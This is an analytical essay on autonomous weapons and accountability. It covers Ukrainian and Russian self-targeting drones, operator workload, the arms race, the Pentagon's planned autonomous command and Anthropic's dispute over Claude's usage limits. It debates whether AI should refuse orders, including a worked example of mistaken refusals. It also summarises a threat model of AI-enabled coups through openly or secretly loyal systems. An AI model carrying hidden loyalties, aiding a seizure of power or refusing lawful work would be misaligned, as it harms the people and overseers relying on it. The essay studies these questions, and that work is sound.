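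The question of who answers for force hardly comes up in most of the missions, because the robots are carrying supplies such as water and ammunition, not attacking anyone. When a remotely operated robot fires, the operator and the commander who gave the order answer for it, as they would have with the armed robots the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007.

### Costs, and a country short of young men

Nobody has published a full comparison of what robots and soldiers cost, so it is hard to say which is cheaper. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that one Ukrainian ground robot, the Odyssey, cost $35,000. The Ukrainian state owes the family of a soldier killed in action 15 million hryvnias, roughly $350,000. If an Odyssey survives ten supply trips on average, the robot costs $3,500 per trip. That is less than the expected payment to the family if a soldier making the same trip would have more than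 a 1 in 100 chance of being killed.

This leaves out the robot's operator and mechanic, and the soldier's pay and training. It also values a life at no more than the compensation, which no decent government does. Saving money is therefore a weak reason for Ukraine to use robots on the most dangerous roads, where it would want them even if they cost more. On safer roads, a truck with a driver is probably still cheaper.

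The shortage matters more than the price, because money can't increase the number of young people available to serve. Citing a defence ministry report, Reuters reported in August 2025 that South Korea's armed forces had shrunk by a fifth in six years, to 450,000. The number of 20-year-old men had fallen by 30 per cent between 2019 and 2025. A ceasefire would ease Ukraine's shortage, but South Korea already knows roughly how many boys will reach military age in the 2030s. It has long sought machines to help guard its border with North Korea, and in 2010 it tested a sentry gun there that could detect an intruder and demand a password. Officials said that a soldier had to approve any shot.

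As Shay pointed out in 2010, a robot that needs its own operator may not reduce the number of people an army needs. It can still ease a shortage of soldiers by moving its operator out of danger, because fewer deaths mean fewer soldiers to replace. But Ukraine's ministry reports a continuing need for trained operators. To need fewer of them, an army has to let each one run several machines or let the machines run themselves.

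### Cable or computer

Jamming contributes to the same trend. A jammer transmits noise on a drone's frequencies so that the drone cannot pick out its operator's commands, or the operator cannot receive its video. The link is often weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops low behind trees and buildings and nears a jammer protecting the target.

One answer to jamming is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable, thinner than fishing line, which unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. Jamming does not affect light in a glass fibre, so the operator has a clear picture up to the moment of impact and can break off the attack. However, the spool leaves less weight for explosives, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

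It also keeps the operator near the front, where the enemy hunts him. In July 2025, in RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov described a Russian unit called Rubicon whose task was to find and attack Ukrainian drone operators. He wanted operators to be able to fly drones from any city in Ukraine, and later to make the drones autonomous. So force protection, which was already a reason to move operators away from the fighting, is now also a reason to replace them with autonomous systems.

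The other answer is to put a computer on the drone. In the version both armies use widely, the operator picks a target on the screen and software then follows it for the last stretch, even if the link fails. Charter 97's *NYT* (2026), a Belarusian news site's summary of American reporting, describes Ukrainian drones that resist jamming this way. If the link fails before the operator has picked a target, only software that can also pick targets can finish the attack, and only that kind of software makes the operator unnecessary.

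Reports often blur this difference. The Straits Times says that Ukrainian Hornet drones struck supply routes in June 2026 "without human intervention", but also that they locked on to their targets, so a person may still have picked each one.

An invented example shows how much each method adds. Ten drones fly out to attack military trucks on a road, and jamming cuts the link to seven of them, four after the operator has picked a truck and three before. For simplicity, assume that every drone that completes its attack hits its target, and that two out of ten cables would break.

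| How the ten drones are controlled | Hits | Targets that no person confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Radio only | 3 | 0 |
| Fibre-optic cable | 8 | 0 |
| Radio; software finishes attacks on targets the operator picked | 7 | 0 |
| The same, but software also picks a target if the link fails first | 10 | 3 |
| No radio; software picks every target | 10 | 10 |

Full autonomy more than triples the hits compared with plain radio control, the comparison its advocates like to make, but four of the seven extra hits come from software that finishes an attack a person has ordered. Letting the drones pick targets adds only three, and if the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military truck one time in three, one of those three hits is on a civilian lorry. Removing the radio from all ten drones adds no hits. Doing so means the army needs fewer operators, but the drones attack seven more targets without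 human confirmation than those in the fourth row do.

In the fourth row, the number of unconfirmed targets also depends on the enemy. If heavier jamming cuts every link before the operator has picked any targets, the same ten drones select all ten. A commander who switches this fallback on may expect her operators to confirm most strikes, but she has let enemy jamming determine how many they confirm, and she can foresee this before launch. That foresight matters because, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues, once a drone is jammed only what people did beforehand remains relevant to liability, and nobody may be able to verify later what the drone detected.

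### One operator, many machines

If each drone over a battlefield finds a possible target every ten minutes and one operator must approve or refuse every attack, she has 600 seconds for each decision with one drone and 600/N seconds with N drones.

| Drones per operator | Average time per decision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 30 seconds |
| 64 | 9 seconds |
| 200 | 3 seconds |

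If the operator needs 30 seconds to check an alert properly, by enlarging the picture, looking for bystanders and comparing the place with the known positions of her own troops, she can handle twenty drones only if she never rests and the alerts arrive evenly. In practice, they will arrive unevenly. When a convoy appears, five drones may send alerts at once, and she won't look at the fifth picture for two minutes. By then the truck in it may have gone. She can let targets escape, approve them without looking, or ask for a setting that lets the drones attack without waiting for her approval.

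Air defence is already close to the bottom of the table. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press) reports Fedorov's announcement that an interceptor drone tested in combat automated 95 per cent of the work of shooting down a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. The operator clicks on a target and software does the rest. Jet-powered Shaheds fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour. Small Wars Journal (2026), an American online magazine, reported in June that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, was building a battery of 64 interceptors that would need people only at the last step. If 64 attackers arrived within ten minutes and one person had to approve every interception, that person would have about nine seconds for each.

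An operator's quick approval is easier to defend when the target is a drone in the air or a missile aimed at a ship than when it is something on a road. A mistaken interception usually destroys only a drone, although falling wreckage can hurt people and the radar contact might be a crewed aircraft. When the target is a truck or a person, nine seconds is not enough time to find out who is there.

Whether an operator's approval of an attack means anything depends largely on how many machines she supervises. An operator with one drone, a clear picture and ten minutes can refuse an attack and often has good grounds to. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, goes too far when he calls the idea of keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He told UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that operators are almost always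 under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority, and automation bias partly supports him. But someone decides how many machines each operator supervises, and if a planner gives an operator 64 drones and a quota, he should answer for the checks she had no time to make.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Kokhanovskyy told the magazine *New Scientist* that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test about two years earlier. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to the area, cut their communication links and used onboard software to search for targets. He said that nobody could watch the video and that "everything it sees will be killed". People later flew ordinary drones over the site and found that the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers" and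 a truck.

UNITED24 Media, a government-backed Ukrainian outlet, calls his statements the only evidence that soldiers have died in this way. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and no one has published pictures, named the dead or identified the unit that took part. He also builds autonomous drones and stands to gain if people believe they work. But he described conduct that his own government's rules now prohibit, and he had no obvious reason to invent that.

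Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts as fact that the drones killed at least two combatants, and considers this probably the first such case. Gerald Mako, in Small Wars Journal, keeps to "reportedly" and "if confirmed", but thinks that even a disputed report can lead other states to change their plans. Neither can say whether the software recognised soldiers or simply attacked anything that moved or looked warm. The inspection afterwards found what the drones had hit, but could not show what else they would have hit.

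Killing enemy soldiers in battle is lawful, so if the account is accurate and nobody else was in the area, there may have been no crime. But a weapon that attacks everything it detects does not distinguish a rifleman from a medic, a farmer or someone surrendering. The people who chose the area and time therefore had to take all the precautions. They would have needed good evidence that no civilians were there, and once the drones had cut their links, they could not stop them from attacking a wounded soldier.

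Several people could be asked to explain the test: whoever chose the area, the commander who allowed the launch, Kokhanovskyy's engineers if they set the drones' instructions, and officials who knew about it. The defence ministry's current rules require a person to verify the target in the final stage. If that rule already applied in 2024, the commander may have broken it, even if he broke no international law. An investigator would first have to identify these people. Mako warns that weapons of this sort may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations easier to deny.

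### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. One was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running for cover, and the others were men of 41 and 48 (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times). People had sent the drone to a petrol station, where its software would most likely have picked out propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way.

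Nobody disputes the deaths or the explosion, but the claim that software guided the attack rests partly on the missing antenna and on the targeting code that investigators read. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news site in exile, gives further evidence. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. In the wreckage of drones from these attacks, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a minicomputer made by the American company Nvidia. Ukrainian officials said it also contained pictures of the terrain, which helped the drone stay on course.

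These findings are not equally strong. Without an antenna or a cable, no operator could have corrected the drone's course or called it off. The minicomputer is weaker evidence, because a drone can use one only to compare the ground below with stored pictures. The evidence that the drone would pick out a tank is its code, which only Ukrainian experts have described publicly. Reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones, and the company confirmed the model from the pictures. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, although Kramer writes that a forensic team examined it. All the officials involved belong to one side in the war, but the parts of their account that outsiders could check have held up.

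Kateryna Bondar, the drone specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. She called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with such a system. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelenskyy, said in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that Russian drones with self-targeting software had already attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

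Experts describe the machine's role differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said machines were now making decisions to strike. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone "a preprogrammed tool" that had trained in virtual reality to follow specific objects. Kushnikov's description fits the published facts better. If the target was the petrol station, people had chosen it and the software only selected the point to aim at, so the drone might not be autonomous under the US definition. If each tank counts as a target, the drone was autonomous under that definition, because its users had chosen only a class of object.

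The three people died because a drone carrying explosives failed to fly past a building, not because software mistook them for propane tanks. A drone following fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall, and a pilot with a good video link might have steered around it or turned away after seeing people running. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well software tells civilians from military targets, but stronger evidence of the harm that can result when nobody is able to intervene.

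Kramer reports that some experts argue instead that the law should one day require weapons with cameras and computers, because a drone, unlike an ordinary shell, could check what it is about to hit and break off the attack. That is a good argument for software that stops attacks, but the published account of the Zaporizhzhia drone mentions code for recognising targets and none for detecting people and turning away.

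Whoever chose a petrol station in a city as a target has the most to answer for, because that choice put civilians at risk however well the software worked. Local air defence officials told Kramer that the Russians had aimed their tests at military recruitment centres and at the pumps and tanks of petrol stations, and that the reason was unclear. The officers who approved testing experimental weapons over a populated place could have used an empty range. The developers should answer for what they knew about the drone's tendency to crash. Russia is responsible as a state for what its forces did, but there are considerable legal obstacles to convicting any of these people or making the state pay.

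Nvidia bears a smaller share of the responsibility because it did not choose a target or write the targeting code. Its module costs only a few hundred dollars. The company says it sells the module to students, developers and start-ups and does not sell it in Russia, but that it is widely available through resellers. Now that investigators have found the modules in several types of Russian weapon, it is reasonable to ask what Nvidia does about resellers.

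### Whether a war for survival justifies more autonomy

Fedorov, who lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister in the summer of 2026, told the New York Times that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that no deaths from the systems' attacks had been reported. In the same interview, summarised in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, he said that robots and drones should do the fighting whenever possible.

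The Ukrainian case for going further is that a country fighting for its existence cannot accept limits recommended by people in peaceful countries. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, its radio links fail, and Russian units hunt its operators. Each month without autonomous weapons, people may die whom those weapons would have saved. UNITED24 Media reports that some Ukrainians regard the ethical debate as a luxury for peacetime. Hoskins says that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

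This may well be right as a prediction, but it is incomplete as a justification, because the laws of war bind a country that is defending itself as strictly as one that has invaded. One practical reason is that governments at war commonly say their survival is at stake, as Russia's has, so both sides could claim an exception for survival. The rules on distinction and proportionality already allow attacks that the military situation makes necessary, within limits that protect people who are not fighting.

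The argument is stronger about risks that Ukraine takes with its own people. Most of the fighting is on Ukrainian soil, so many of the civilians a faulty Ukrainian drone might kill are Ukrainian citizens, who also suffer if Russian troops advance. An elected government may sometimes expose its people to one danger to spare them a greater one, as it does when it orders artillery to fire near a Ukrainian village. But people in occupied Crimea cannot vote, protest or find out where the tests take place, so they have little say in whether the danger is worth it.

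Armed forces also have to show that they need the particular weapon. The need to beat jamming justifies using software to complete an attack that a person has ordered, and controlling weapons by cable where the cable reaches. It justifies letting software pick targets only if neither of these methods would work and the attack is worth the extra risk of hitting the wrong people. Bombing a radar far behind the front might meet both conditions. Sending drones to destroy everything in a field is harder to defend unless commanders have excellent evidence about who is there.

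Ukraine's official position is still that a person must verify the target. The same article says that Ukraine has no general policy on autonomous weapons, so a developer and a willing unit could try one and tell the public two years later. If ministers think that survival requires more autonomy, they could change the rule openly and state where, against what and for how long the new rule applies. Ukrainians would then know who is responsible when a drone hits the wrong target.

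## 2023 to 2026: rivalry between states, and robots that do not refuse orders

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous machines within two years. She said China's biggest military advantage was mass, meaning it had more ships, missiles and people. The United States would respond with large numbers of its own machines, which she said would be harder to hit and plan against.

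According to the argument from rivalry, a state that holds back loses if its opponent fields faster or more numerous machines. Both sides therefore deploy them, even if both would prefer limits. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to deploy autonomous weapons, and each scores the result from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
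| A deploys | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

A scores one point more by deploying, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both deploy and each scores 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

This assumes that the weapons work. If a state's own machines make errors that lower its score by c points, for example by shooting down its aircraft or starting a fight it did not want, the state gains from deploying them only when c is less than 1. When c is greater than 1, it does better to hold back even if its rival deploys. But the table does not score harm to foreign civilians. A government that ignores the harm its machines' errors do to them will underestimate c and deploy too early.

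The two states could also agree to hold back and check on each other. Checking is difficult because a software update may be all that separates a remotely operated drone from an autonomous one. A state can also respond to a rival's machines by jamming them, shooting them down or building more remotely operated ones.

### What governments have said about their rivals

Replicator fell short of its target. Press reports in 2025 put its deliveries in the hundreds after two years.

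Chinese officials have reasoned much as Hicks did. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and that China risked falling a technological generation behind. President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces. In Russia, President Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", though he added that nobody should have a monopoly. In June 2025 he said that Russia was creating a separate branch of its armed forces for uncrewed systems. None of these statements commits China or Russia to letting machines choose targets on their own.

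The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason American forces may have to adopt fully autonomous systems. According to a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, officials approved the text without telling the public, and the Pentagon has not released it. The doctrine describes today's systems as ones in which a person initiates an action, and envisions systems in which AI initiates it and a person monitors. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

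A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing current practice, so the statement is compatible with a doctrine about the future. But Chinese planners also have to prepare for the future, and will probably give more weight to the doctrine than to the reassurance. Their preparations would then be further evidence of the advances that the doctrine cites as justification.

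Governments can also be wrong about how far ahead a rival is. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led US intelligence analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far fewer than they had forecast. Autonomous weapons are even harder to count from above, because the autonomy is in the software.

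### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that he wants to establish by 1 October 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, in which fighting units, engineers and companies learn quickly from one another. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Hegseth named the project after the 1415 battle in which a smaller English army beat the French with longbows.

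The word "autonomous" is used loosely here. In 2026, the Pentagon's office for uncrewed systems sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). These figures do not separate autonomous weapons from machines that fly to a fixed point.

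In early December the Autonomous Warfare Command had not yet been established. A memo of 30 November gives the project until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers, and until 7 January 2027 to send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days. However, the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may require new legislation.

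The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers. But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in the annual defence bill is doubtful. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) adds that the start-up funds were to come from a separate spending bill that may not pass. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, says in Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill 'Not Going To Happen'* that a version with about $100 billion for defence has better prospects.

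The project's leaders wrote in the memo that if Congress does not legislate, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. This would save time, but lawmakers would lose an opportunity to ask, before approving the command, what its weapons may attack and who will answer for their mistakes.

### Deploying a weapon before it can be trusted

Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, promise to use evidence to decide which machines the armed forces buy in large numbers. In an October letter quoted by MeriTalk, they list "competitions, exercises and combat performance" as the tests. Competitions and exercises can reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. In combat, a faulty weapon can injure or kill people it was not meant to hit, and the armed forces learn about those faults only if somebody counts these victims as well as the successful hits.

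Drone specialist Kateryna Bondar says in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention does not yet do what was promised. Even so, a government may decide that it cannot wait, because its rival is going ahead.

Under Additional Protocol I, a state must still protect civilians even if its enemy breaks the law, so an enemy's faster weapon does not excuse it from that duty. Rivalry can be a good reason to develop a weapon, test it and train people to use it. Launching it is a separate decision, which depends on where it will be used and what else is available. A navy under attack in the open sea, with no civilians nearby and no other way to stop the attackers, has a strong case for using a weapon that has passed only some of its tests. Its case is much weaker if it would be sending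 the weapon into a harbour full of fishing boats.

Rivalry is also a poor excuse for untested weapons because every side in an arms race could use it to justify its own.

Rivalry can even make responsibility easier to assign, because a minister who says there is no time to finish testing a weapon knows she is taking a risk. Himmelreich's argument about commanders who knowingly take risks therefore applies to her more clearly than to an officer at the front, who may have been told that the weapon was ready.

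### Machines that do not desert or disobey

Governments seldom say publicly that they want robots because robots obey. Gordon Johnson, who worked on robots at the US Joint Forces Command, came close in 2005, when he told the *New York Times*, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Commanders have legitimate reasons to value this reliability. In Ukraine, for example, so many soldiers are absent without leave that generals have to plan without knowing who will be there.

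Obedience can also protect civilians. Steven Green and his companions committed their crimes near Mahmudiyah without orders. A machine that did exactly what its commander ordered would not commit such crimes without being told to, but it would also carry out criminal orders.

The law relies on soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, meaning those that are obviously illegal. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, following such an order is not a defence to a war crime.

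Refusing orders has saved lives. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police imposed a curfew on several Arab villages while many villagers were out working and did not know about it. The police commander, Major Shmuel Malinki, had ordered his men to shoot anyone found outside after five o'clock. In Kafr Qasim, the police obeyed and killed nearly fifty people coming home. Officers in neighbouring villages disobeyed the same order and let the villagers through. An Israeli court convicted Malinki and seven others, and wrote that a "black flag" flies over an order of this kind. Autonomous weapons with the same instructions would have fired in every village, whereas the operators of remotely controlled robots could still have refused.

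Soldiers' refusals also limit what rulers can do to their own people. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet Union, but members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. A single refusal is often not enough to stop an order. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese army imprisoned him and sent other commanders.

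Disobedient soldiers can also overthrow an elected government, and robots that never mutiny might protect it. Whether obedient robots make a country safer therefore depends on who controls them.

### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power. They argue that anyone attempting this has until now needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, the plotters no longer need their cooperation.

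They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone involved in developing the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed until the systems were running a large part of the armed forces. Or a few people could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan and carry out the coup.

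A coup is harder to keep secret when it needs more people. Suppose, for illustration, that seizing a capital takes 2,000 soldiers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot. Someone will almost certainly expose it. If one operator can run 50 armed robots that each replace a soldier, the plotters need only 40 operators, and the chance that at least one exposes the plot falls to about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99^40). The plotters could reduce it further, because 40 loyal people are easier to find than 2,000. If the robots needed no operators, the plot would involve hardly anyone who could refuse to take part.

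This warning concerns the future. Rough terrain can still stop ground robots, so they will not occupy a capital soon. Plotters would also have to deal with other armed units, and with civil servants and citizens who could refuse to cooperate. But armies may replace soldiers gradually and for good reasons, such as saving lives, without deciding to give up the protection that soldiers' consent provides.

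### Whether a weapon should be able to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers build AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist in a coup. They also want independent experts to check the systems for secret loyalties, and armed forces to use several suppliers so that no single company can corrupt every machine. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues similarly propose that AI agents should refuse to break important laws even when a government official orders them to.

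One objection to robots that can refuse orders is that commanders cannot rely on them. Suppose an army gives its robots 10,000 orders, of which 10 are manifestly unlawful. The robots' software refuses 9 of those 10, but it also mistakenly refuses 1 per cent of the lawful orders. About 100 of the roughly 109 refusals are then mistakes, and one of them might leave a platoon without support while the enemy overruns it. An enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could also trigger one deliberately.

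The objection is weaker when the limits are narrow and fixed in advance. Software that cannot judge every attack might still block an armed robot from operating in its own country's capital without a code from outside the military. Commanders can test a limit like that before a battle and plan around it, and they already rely on soldiers who have a duty to refuse some orders. A robot that refuses by holding its fire is also much less dangerous than one that attacks against orders.

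An override can defeat the purpose, however. The two-person override that Arkin considered for his ethical governor might stop one reckless operator. In a coup, both people might be plotters, so at least one of the two override codes should belong to someone the ruler cannot appoint or dismiss.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), his memorandum calls for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires an updated directive on autonomous weapons, which was due within 90 days according to Edwards's *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (2026). In Edwards's summary, the systems must be steerable, controllable and safe from unauthorised interference.

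Part of this is uncontroversial, since no one wants a drone that takes orders from a hacker or starts an attack no officer has authorised. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people must be confident AI will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

But respect for the chain of command, which protects against a disobedient machine, does not protect against a coup by the people at the top of the chain. The memorandum also restricts officials' use of AI for censorship and unlawful surveillance, whereas Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want the software itself to refuse if an official ignores the law.

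### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute raised the same question of who sets the limits. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

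The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Otherwise he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or perhaps invoke a law to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the supply chain risk designation followed.

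Anthropic justified the restriction on weapons by saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that his spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said in February that the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides' stated aims therefore overlapped, and they disagreed mainly about whether a company could write the limit into a contract or whether the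 law and government policy should be the only limits. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The judge found no reasonable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude, Anthropic could not access it, see directly how the Pentagon used it, or enforce the restrictions by technical means. The judge added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

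On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law applies to what it does, whatever its reasons. The courts' findings about the technology are less contradictory than they seem, because a company that cannot alter an installed model still decides how to train the next one.

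The Pentagon has meanwhile moved away from Claude. In September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off it by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the two judges had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

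The Pentagon has the better argument about authority. Voters can remove a government, but they have no say over a company's terms of use, and another supplier might impose restrictions they would find outrageous. Anthropic has the better argument about knowledge, because the people who train a model are likely to learn of its failures first. If they believe the model will hit the wrong people, they should say so and may refuse to sell it for that purpose. On Sparrow's account, a buyer who is warned of this and uses the model anyway takes on the responsibility for what it does.

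The Pentagon also seems able to work with a supplier that sets such a limit. OpenAI says its defence contracts prohibit using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a contract is a weak way to set rules about killing, because the parties can renegotiate it in private and the government can replace a supplier that objects. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. If Congress prohibited some uses of autonomous weapons, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them, and a defence secretary could not remove the limit by changing suppliers.

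## 2012 to November 2026: attempts to require human control

The Pentagon already had its own rules on autonomous weapons before its dispute with Anthropic. Directive 3000.09 dates from November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later announced Replicator, approved a revision in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart of the decisions a new weapon must pass, but it still did not ban the development or use of such weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the revision the directive's first major update in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

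In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered another update, due by about 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. In July, Tan argued that the definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

Campaigners wanted a limit in international law, which a defence secretary could not rewrite. In 2013 the British disarmament group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" as the standard. The phrase resembles "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of the US Defense Department's 2012 directive, but a weapon can meet one standard and fail the other.

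### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no minimum level. American diplomats have told other governments that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the place. A ship's captain exercises judgment when she decides that it is safe to leave the gun on automatic. An officer who sends a drone to look for tanks exercises it when she chooses where the drone will search. The directive therefore permits a weapon that nobody can contact in flight, if someone exercised appropriate judgment before launching it.

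The requirements for the weapon itself are more specific. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. A system that failed to detect Marines hiding under a cardboard box should fail such a test. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further instructions from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its displays and switch its functions on and off. If its software changes, testers must check it again. But the directive requires only "sufficient confidence" and sets no maximum error rate, so officials decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

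Some weapons also need approval from the top of the Pentagon. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence review them before formal development begins, and senior officials review them again before the armed forces field them. Four groups are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the target;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects such as missiles;
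- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, is harder to defend than the one for crewed ships. The best argument for automatic fire is that waiting may kill the crew, but delay on an uncrewed boat risks only the boat. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need, and a government that believes it is losing an arms race may judge many needs to be urgent.

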